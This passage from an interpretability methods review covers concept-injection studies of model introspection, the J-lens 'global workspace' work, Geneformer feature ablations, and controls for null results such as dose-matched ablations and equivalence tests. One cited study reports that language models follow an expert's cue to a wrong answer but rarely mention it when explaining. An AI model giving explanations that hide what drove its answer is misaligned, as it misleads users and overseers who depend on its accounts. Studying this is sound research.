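In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) objected that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. They also criticised Macar and colleagues for relying on a language model to grade free-form answers. They studied attention heads instead, and used a task that needs no grader. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected token or with "none". When there was an injection,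 Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B chose the right token 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. When the researchers injected random directions of the same size instead, the models scored below chance.

To find the heads responsible, Zou and colleagues patched head outputs between runs with and without an injection. In each model they found 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of all heads. Patching these from an injected run into a clean run made the model report a position more often, and the reverse patch made it answer "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads to their clean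 values suppressed the report even when the router heads still carried a position.

Zou and colleagues searched separately for each direction of patching, so the gate heads that are sufficient for a report may not be the ones that are necessary for it. A training procedure also selected the heads for their effect on the answer, which raises some of the worries about DAS from the previous section. Those worries are milder here because the researchers patched whole head outputs from real runs, tested the heads on new concepts, and found larger effects than with random sets of heads from the same layers.

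Both accounts include a gate that controls whether the model reports an injection or gives its default denial. The resemblance is encouraging, but neither study tests the other's findings. Zou and colleagues did not ablate Macar and colleagues' features, so their objection to transcoders is a reason for caution, not evidence that the features are wrong. A search over attention heads would not find these features either, because a transcoder substitutes for an MLP. The gates may also work differently. Macar and colleagues' gate features promote "no" until something suppresses them, whereas Zou and colleagues define gate heads only by the effect of changing their outputs.

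The two studies could have found different parts of one mechanism, or two separate mechanisms, since noticing a concept and locating a token are different tasks. Lindsey thought the most prosaic explanation of the original results was several circuits, each supporting one narrow ability. To decide between these possibilities, a researcher would have to use one model and one task. They could patch the gate heads from an injected run into a clean run while holding the gate features at their clean values. If the model still reported an injection, the heads must work at least partly without those features.

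### One model, a null result and a positive result

An independent researcher could not reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B. A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection, named the concept before its own text could reveal it, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, while Llama succeeded in none of 400. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on how Anthropic trains its models.

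This replication used the same intervention on a different model. A null result in Llama therefore shows at most that the effect doesn't generalise, not that the original effect in Claude was an artifact.

Even that conclusion seems too strong, because Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got positive results from the same Llama model. They tested 821 concepts and counted only responses coherent enough to judge. Depending on the layer, 4.3% to 31.7% of these responses reported an injection, and 0.7% to 12.9% named the right concept. In 50 runs without an injection, Llama never reported one.

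The choice of layer could explain much of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald got their highest rates at layer 30. Detection was rarest at layer 70 and correct naming at layer 80. The failed replication used layer 84 for its main trials and otherwise tried only layers 70, 90 and 100. If the model succeeded in 0.7% of trials, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The true chance of a null result was probably higher, because 0.7% is a share of coherent responses only and the failed replication used a stricter criterion. At a rate of 12.9%, a null result would have been practically impossible. The failed replication also tested only two concepts and ran the model at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected how it responded to the injection.

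The criterion matters because detecting an injection and identifying the concept may be separate abilities. In Qwen3-235B, the other model that Lederman and Mahowald studied, 75% of the wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Placing the concept word in the model's earlier reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. A test that requires both abilities misses cases where the model detects the injection but can't name the concept.

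The positive result has its own weakness, because runs without an injection don't measure how often an injected model says yes for some other reason. At one setting, injection made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is genuine at some layers, because the model claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it said yes to any of these other questions. But the false-positive rate at those layers is well above zero.

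### Vectors for what a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a small part of a model's activations holds concepts that the model can report and use in reasoning. To find these concepts, they measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, on average over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens:

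$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the direction for "rugby" makes the model slightly more likely, on average, to say "rugby" now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions.

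The main intervention swaps two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had thought of a sport and was about to answer "Soccer", swapping soccer for rugby changed the answer to "Rugby".

These directions affect the model's words partly by construction, so Gurnee and colleagues also made concept vectors by a second method that doesn't use the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps.

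| Vector used for the swap | New concept reaches the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector | 88% |
| J-space part of the average-difference vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the average-difference vector | 5% |

The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector, so a decomposition can miss nearly all of a vector's variance and still capture the part that matters for a particular behaviour. This share of the variance corresponds to about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling the two parts to the same size enlarged the J-space part nearly four times as much as the remainder. The table shows that the J-space part has more effect than the remainder when both are the same size, but it doesn't show how they compare at their natural sizes.

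The researchers mostly answered this objection with a separate experiment. They injected each part and asked the model to report the concept, and the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. They also repeated the swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer. The remainder's effect fell to zero, so even its small influence had passed through the J-space.

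The paper's claims about reasoning are harder to explain as effects on the next word. In multi-step arithmetic, the J-lens vectors for successive intermediate values worked in different bands of layers, in the order the calculation requires. Average-difference vectors worked in the same bands. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 Othello study, considers this significant corroboration in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. That seems right, because one method uses gradients and the other averages activations, so they are unlikely to fail in the same way.

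### What carried over to Qwen

Nanda and two collaborators also repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used the same method but computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and they had to write new test questions to suit a weaker model.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
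| Concepts in other languages, read and swapped | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations between words | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
| Factual questions with an intermediate step | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda only partly replicated the result for factual questions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first represent France and then Paris. If swapping France for another country changes the answer, France seems to be an intermediate step. But the vectors for France and Paris may overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which overlap alone would not produce. In Qwen,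 swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda therefore reproduced the effect but not the comparison that supports its interpretation. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many linearly related pairs.

Nanda left the cause of the failures in poetry and arithmetic open because they could plausibly reflect his own mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. The new questions had gone through little quality control. The successes with other languages show that the lens worked on Qwen in general, but not that it worked for rhymes or numbers. Elsewhere in the commentary, he points out that many models split numbers into separate digits. In those models, a value such as 22 has no single token and therefore no J-lens vector, so a swap could miss it even if the model had computed it.

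Leaving the failures unresolved is reasonable, but it makes the replication one-sided. Nanda counted the low association scores as a success after inspecting examples, but did not count the two failures against the claim. The average-difference vectors could be a fairer test. If they changed Qwen's answers to arithmetic problems and the J-lens vectors did not, the problem would be with the lens. If neither changed Qwen's answers to problems it reliably solves, Qwen may not store the intermediate values the way Claude does.

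### An effect from steering but not from ablation

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases that English-centred vocabularies have to split up. Using the lens, Nanda and his collaborators found four such tokens, with meanings like "what does it mean" and "this sentence", that appeared when a sentence was ambiguous. They call these "interpretative meta-tokens" and suggest the tokens represent the model's decision to work out what kind of text it is reading.

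To test this, they steered against the four tokens on prompts that contained a pun, a rhyme or a request for wordplay. They used two prompts of each kind and sampled 50 responses to each. With steering, the model recognised the context less often. Told that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but in one steered response it listed the health benefits of eggs. Ablating the same tokens had little effect.

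Nanda expects ablation with the lens to remove only a fraction of a concept, which would explain the null result. But for the reasons given earlier, an effect that appears only below zero is weak evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction. The researchers had also chosen the largest strength at which the model remained coherent for each prompt and vector. They excluded incoherent and off-topic responses, but a slightly impaired model might still miss a pun and take the sentence literally, and that response would pass both checks.

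Steering at any single token also had no effect. It worked only when applied to the punctuation and all the template tokens after it or, for the rhymes, to every token. The information may be available at several positions, as in the redundancy cases, or the total steering may have needed to be stronger. The experiment supports the claim that these directions can influence how Qwen interprets a sentence, but it doesn't yet show that Qwen relies on them. Nanda describes the results as preliminary and says that the tokens may only indicate confusion.

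### Component ablations that found nothing

Geneformer is a transformer trained on about 30 million cells, each represented as a list of genes ranked by how active they are. An earlier study ablated whole attention heads and MLP layers, including heads that seemed to encode which genes regulate which, and found no effect on the model's behaviour. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, switched off single SAE features instead and did find an effect.

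Kendiukhov chose 50 features at layer 11 that matched well-documented biological processes, such as cell differentiation. Kendiukhov then ablated each feature and compared how much the model's output scores changed for genes involved in that process and for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The average change was −0.116 for genes involved in the process and −0.005 for the others.

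Kendiukhov concludes that the model's biological computations lie in directions in the residual stream rather than in individual heads or layers, which is why coarser ablations miss them. This is plausible, because a feature at layer 11 can combine what many earlier components wrote, and the remaining components may supply enough when one is removed. But the second study changed the measure as well as the intervention. The first study looked for a change in behaviour, while the second looked at where the changes in scores were concentrated. The ratio of two changes can be high even if both are too small to matter, so the feature ablations might also have given a null result on the first study's measure.

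The ratio may also result partly from the test's design. Kendiukhov labelled each feature by the 20 genes on which it fired most strongly. Ablating a feature changes the activations only where it fires, so the effects should be larger on those genes and similar ones, whatever the feature represents. A control could subtract a random vector of the same size at the same positions. If the ratio stayed near 2.36, it would reflect where the feature fires rather than what it encodes.

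The same procedure showed no specificity in scGPT, another single-cell model, where the median ratio was 0.98. Kendiukhov attributes this to using a placeholder activity level of 1.0 for every gene, because the original values were no longer available. If the placeholder stopped the features from firing on their usual genes, we can't use this result to distinguish between the two explanations.

Learned features mostly supported the part of the earlier null result that concerned gene regulation. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene usually changed at least one feature, but the changed features matched the genes it is known to control for only 3 of 48 regulatory genes. The SAE's training data came from a single cell line, which might have explained the low count, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on cells from several tissues.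 The best of them raised the count only to 5 of 48.

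## Controls that make a null result informative

Badly chosen features, a backup component and a false claim about the mechanism can all produce the same null result. Their effects differ in other experiments, so a researcher can test for them one at a time. In the steps below, an intervention's dose is the amount of the named variable that it removes.

1. Rerun the original intervention in the new setup. If it no longer works, a change of model, prompts or measure may explain the null result, whatever the features do.
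2. Measure the proxy's dose. If the proxy removed almost none of the variable, it barely tested the mechanism.
3. Weaken the original intervention to the same dose and record its effect. If that changes nothing either, the dose was too small to affect the behaviour.
4. Run the proxy on a mechanism that researchers already understand. If it finds nothing there, the problem may be the method in general.
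5. Compare the proxy with random interventions of equal size. This separates the loss of the variable from general damage, which can imitate an effect or cancel one.
6. Ablate the features together with any suspected backup. If only the joint ablation changes the behaviour, redundancy explains the null result.
7. State the smallest effect that would matter, and test whether the proxy's effect is reliably smaller than that. If the data can't show this, the experiment was too small or too noisy.

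The researcher has to choose the margin in the last step before seeing the proxy's result.

### Recovering the original effect

Several disagreements in the previous section arose because the second test used a different model, layer or measure. Rerunning the original intervention in the new setup would have revealed this, but only if the code made the change the researcher intended.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake of this kind in existing code for GPT-2. Each attention head produces its own output, and a projection matrix then mixes the outputs of all the heads before the block adds the result to the residual stream. The code was supposed to switch off one head, but it zeroed a head-sized slice of the block's output after the mixing. This removed part of many heads' contributions without isolating any one head. Huang ablated all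 144 heads of GPT-2 small both ways on a task that involved repeating a sequence of words. The heads' effects under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. This mistake could produce a null result for a head that matters, or an effect for one that doesn't. Huang's code now runs a short test before each experiment to check that the ablation zeroes only the requested head's slice.

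The measure must also be able to change. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right but none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.41 nats on copying and about 0.27 nats on arithmetic (by subtraction from Huang's figures). Accuracy on arithmetic couldn't fall below 0%, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no effect there and might have concluded that the heads were specific to copying. The difference in log-probability effects between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

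### Matching the dose

Direction ablation usually removes more of the variable than feature ablation does, so their effects aren't directly comparable. In the constructed example from the section on what removing features leaves behind, the chosen features carried 60% of the variable, and the expected fall from ablating them was only 12 percentage points.

To find this number in a real network, the researcher can apply the original intervention at the proxy's dose. Let $\Delta$ be everything that the feature ablation subtracts from the activation. The part of it that lies along the original direction $v$ is $(v \cdot \Delta)\,v$, and the dose-matched intervention subtracts only that part:

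$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i \qquad\qquad h' = h - (v \cdot \Delta)\,v$$

Both edits now change $v \cdot h$ by the same amount. The match should hold on each prompt and token, not just on average, because the behaviour may change only when the variable falls below a threshold. Both edits should also act at the same layer. If the original direction ablation covered every layer, restricting the matched version to one layer will weaken it further, and the researcher can report both versions.

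If the original intervention was a patch, moving the activation only part of the way towards its value in the other run also weakens the intervention.

### What an interval can exclude

Suppose the dose-matched direction ablation lowers the behaviour by 12 points. The researcher then ablates the features and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the drop, with negative values meaning the behaviour became more common.

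| Interval for the fall, in points | Compatible with no effect | Compatible with 12 points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +5 | Yes | No | Counts against the features' role |
| −3 to +14 | Yes | Yes | Decides nothing |
| +7 to +16 | No | Yes | Supports the features' role |
| −9 to −4 | No | No | Effect in the wrong direction |

The first two results are both "not significant", and many papers would report them in the same words. They differ mostly in sample size. If the ablation changes the outcome on about 15% of prompts, in either direction, the wide interval corresponds to about 80 prompts and the narrow one to about 360.

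The 12 points are also an estimate, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the two interventions. If the interval for the dose-matched effect is 8 to 16 points and the errors are independent, the 11-point difference in the first row has an interval of about 5 to 17 points, and the interval for the difference in the second row includes zero.

The first row refutes the claim that ablating these features removes what made the direction ablation work. Both edits changed $v \cdot h$ equally, so they differed only in what the feature ablation removed orthogonal to $v$. If the behaviour depended on this activation only through $v \cdot h$, the two edits would have had the same effect.

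A two-dimensional example shows how the features can carry the direction without carrying the variable. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, but the later layers read the activation along $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosine is 0.8, so ablating $v$ removes much of what the later layers use. Now take a feature that contributes $(6, -8)$. Ablating it lowers the reading along $v$ by 6 but doesn't change the reading along $w$, because $0.8 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 8 = 0$. The dose-matched edit subtracts $(6, 0)$, which lowers the reading along $w$ by 4.8. The original direction was close to the right one, but the feature overlapped only with the component of $v$ orthogonal to $w$, which the later layers don't read.

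So the first row doesn't contradict the original finding, since the dose-matched run reproduced it. Other features in the same dictionary, or features in a different dictionary, could still represent the variable. The tested features could also have a small role, because the interval includes a fall of up to 5 points.

Whether 5 points is small enough to ignore depends on the margin. If the researcher decided beforehand that an effect under 6 points (half of the dose-matched effect) wouldn't matter, they can run an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests to check that the effect is reliably below +6 and reliably above −6. Running both at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies between −6 and +6. In the first row, that interval runs from about −2.4 to +4.4, so the features' effect counts as equivalent to zero for this purpose. With a margin of 4 points, the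 same data would fail the test.

### How features score on variables that are known to exist

A positive control needs a variable that the network certainly represents. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used facts about things such as cities, and only those that the model already gave correctly. For example, a researcher replaces part of the activation for Paris in the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" with the corresponding part for Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the model's answer should change from Europe to Asia, but its answer about the language spoken in Paris should still be French. The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

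On Llama 2 7B, with cities and other entities that were not in the training data, SAE features scored 48.6%. A selected set of neurons scored 52.2%, a subspace found by DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS also trained to leave the other facts unchanged scored 60.1%. The SAE features did slightly worse than no intervention, which would score about 50% because it would never change the intended answer and never disturb the others. Part of the reason may be reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge makes the SAE intervention less faithful to the model. They also chose the SAE features by how well those features detected a fact, but trained the neuron mask and the subspaces on the effect of the swap.

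In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed that last difference. They trained a mask to select the neurons or SAE features whose replacement had the right effect, and again used DAS to find supervised subspaces. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Gemma 2 2B that had the predicted result, at each method's best layer.

| Variable | Supervised subspace (DAS) | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
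|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Position of the correct choice in a quiz | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Carrying the one in addition | 35 | 43 | 44 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that, across their tasks, SAE features are no better than neurons for finding known variables. In the three rows about cities, half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not, so an intervention that changed nothing would again score about 50%. The SAE features improved on that baseline about half as much as DAS did.

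A null result from retesting a finding about countries with this SAE would be weak evidence, because even features selected for their effect on the country variable scored only 56%. Calibrating on continents, where the score was 72%, would have made the method look much more sensitive, although both variables are facts about the same cities. Collins's question about the substitute signal applies here too, since even a close substitute can mislead.

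The last row shows why it is important to check that the control variable exists. All the methods did badly in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues say that the model may not have a variable for carrying the one, or may represent it nonlinearly. A null result from SAE features would therefore not be evidence about SAEs in particular. Agreement between methods can sometimes help show whether the model is the cause. In Llama 2, five supervised methods all had trouble separating a city's country from its language, but could separate its language from its continent. The shared difficulty suggests that the model itself entangles country and language.

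A researcher can run a similar test on any SAE. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask to copy feature strengths from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, decodes the result and inserts it into the residual stream. This tests substitution, whereas a null result usually comes from ablation. A closer control would ablate the features selected for a known fact and check whether the model can still state it.

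### Random edits of equal size

Ablating a component changes the residual stream, and the network may be sensitive to a change of that size at that place whatever the component computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image as a sequence. They applied mean ablation to one block at a time. For comparison, they took the change this made to the residual stream, shuffled its channels and added the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change had the same length and entered at the same place, but was unrelated to what the block had computed.

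The most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which would normally make that block seem the most important in the model, but its shuffled versions lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Across all 12 blocks of the smallest model, the 90% interval for the average difference between real and shuffled damage was −0.044 to +0.016 points. This was well within the margin of ±0.10 points that Kousar and Zia chose after a pilot but before their main runs, based partly on how much the damage varied between shuffles of the same block.

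They also showed that the comparison could detect a difference. In two attention-only image classifiers, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than shuffled ones.

The equivalence result still needs some caution, because the margin of 0.10 points is nearly a third of the average damage the blocks did, which was only 0.34 points. Relative to that damage, the blocks' content mattered about as much as it did in one of the two comparison models. In that model, six blocks did significantly more damage than their shuffled versions and two did significantly less, and these differences nearly cancelled in the average. An equivalence test on an average can therefore pass, or almost pass, even when none of the individual effects is close to zero.

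A control may need to match how a direction was fitted as well as its size. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked language models multiple-choice questions after telling them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 points, but the models rarely mentioned it when they explained their answers. To test whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue, he fitted a direction for the cued option and removed it. In one model, this had more effect than removing a random direction drawn to match how the activations normally vary. But removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it evidently came from how he fitted the direction.

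For learned features, the equivalent control is to repeat the whole selection procedure with scrambled labels and ablate whatever it selects. The researcher should also measure the size of each edit, since ablating two directions of length one can remove very different amounts. In Eftekharizadeh's study, a fourth model passed the controls on one measure, but the result was hard to interpret because the cue and control edits differed in size.

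### Joint ablations need joint controls

Removing all six attention blocks from the MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. The single-block ablations therefore missed most of the blocks' combined contribution.

Two changes to the residual stream add up if they point in the same direction, even if neither is related to the task. A control that shuffles each block's change differently destroys this alignment, which makes the real joint effect look unusually large by comparison. When Kousar and Zia used a different shuffle for each of the six blocks, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. It fell by 7.8 points when they preserved the alignment by using one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network. The real joint ablation still reduced accuracy far more.

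For pairs of blocks, the conclusion depended on the control. In four pairs, the two blocks together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and controls with different shuffles did not. When the controls used a shared shuffle, three of the four showed nearly as much extra damage as the real pairs. Someone explaining a null result by redundancy could have claimed that the blocks in all four pairs back each other up, but only one pair passed the stricter shared-shuffle test.

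Kousar and Zia used a positive control for another joint experiment. Mamba blocks have settings that vary with the input. Fixing those settings in a single block of an image classifier lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, and fixing them in all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 1.14 points. To check that their method could detect a stronger dependence, they applied the same code to a small language model that had to repeat random sequences of tokens, a task that requires input-dependent settings. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero, so the modest effect in the image classifier is unlikely to mean that the code did nothing.

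### An effect in the wrong direction

An intervention can also have a clear effect that is the opposite of the predicted one. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) looked for circuits by grouping attention heads that tended to focus strongly on the same inputs, then ablated each group and compared the damage with the damage from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size.

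OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Xu used 637 inputs that took similar routes through the model to find a group of 22 attention heads. If the group was a circuit for those inputs, ablating it should have increased the model's prediction loss, especially on those inputs. Instead, the loss fell by 0.65 nats on them and by 1.25 nats on the other 1,363. Ablating random sets of heads lowered the loss by only 0.08 and 0.20 nats on average, respectively.

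Xu calls a result in the wrong direction "much harder to explain away than a noisy null". A low dose, a partial backup or an unresponsive measure can explain a null result because each brings an effect closer to zero, but none would normally reverse it. In terms of the odds rule, a large reversed effect is improbable if the mechanism is real, even when the test has low sensitivity. It can still happen, because self-repair sometimes overshoots and general damage could reverse the sign. The random sets partly address the concern about general damage, since they had much less effect than the 22 heads.

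Xu reports that no measure showed the predicted damage on the 637 inputs, but the logit of the correct token fell by 1.52 on them, more than with random heads. Xu's own criteria count a fall in this logit as damage. Xu's conclusion therefore depends on the loss, which does support it. The loss is the better measure here because a token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others. Lowering every logit equally would reduce the correct token's logit without changing the loss or any prediction.

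The choice of baseline mattered in another of Xu's tests. Ablating nine chosen heads in the model Pythia 1B raised the loss by only 0.05 nats, which would look like a null result without a control. Ablating random sets of nine heads lowered the loss by 0.24 nats on average, so the loss was 0.29 nats higher with the chosen heads ablated than with random ones ablated. Accuracy also fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

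### Whether "not established" is too lenient

Eftekharizadeh proposes an asymmetric rule for interpreting such experiments. A positive result counts as evidence for a causal claim only if it beats a control that matches everything relevant except the identity of the variable, and even beating that control may not be enough. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", never the conclusion that the network doesn't use the variable.

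The best argument for this rule is that a researcher can show that a network uses a variable by finding one route by which it affects the behaviour, but showing that the network doesn't use it would require excluding every route. In the experiment with the expert's opinion, the cue was still in the prompt when the model explained its answer, so removing one direction at one token would not stop the model from reading the cue somewhere else or using a representation that the fitted direction missed. Many of the null results in earlier sections came from a poor proxy, so treating every failure as a refutation would discard many real mechanisms.

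The objection to this rule, raised earlier, is that nothing could refute the claim, because its defenders can always suggest another layer, dictionary or nonlinear code. The rule also gives the same verdict for a precise null result and a useless one. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 95% interval for the effect of removing the cue direction ran from −0.0029 to +0.0030, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. The verdict would have been the same if the interval had been a hundred times wider. Because the verdict has no number attached, ten careful failures can look no worse for the claim than one careless failure.

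The rule is strict for a new claim, because a failed test leaves the researcher with nothing to report in its favour, but lenient when an earlier experiment has already persuaded people. Readers can then easily take "not established by this test" to mean "still established by the last one", so the retest changes nobody's mind.

The rule seems right for broad claims, such as the claim that a model uses the cue somewhere when it explains its answer. It is too weak for claims that specify the features, the location and the effect size, because an equivalence test can refute those. Eftekharizadeh's standard already includes a suitable margin of ±0.10, but he uses it to check that the control directions have almost no effect. Applying the same margin to the cue direction in Qwen3-1.7B would support the stronger conclusion that removing this direction at this token has practically no effect on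 the measured output. That conclusion would need evidence that the edit removed a substantial amount and that the output can respond to edits at that token.

In the constructed example, the interval of −3 to +5 points likewise refutes the claim that ablating these features lowers the behaviour by 12 points. It does not establish that some other features in the network carry the variable, and anyone defending that claim has to say which features those are and how large an effect ablating them should have.
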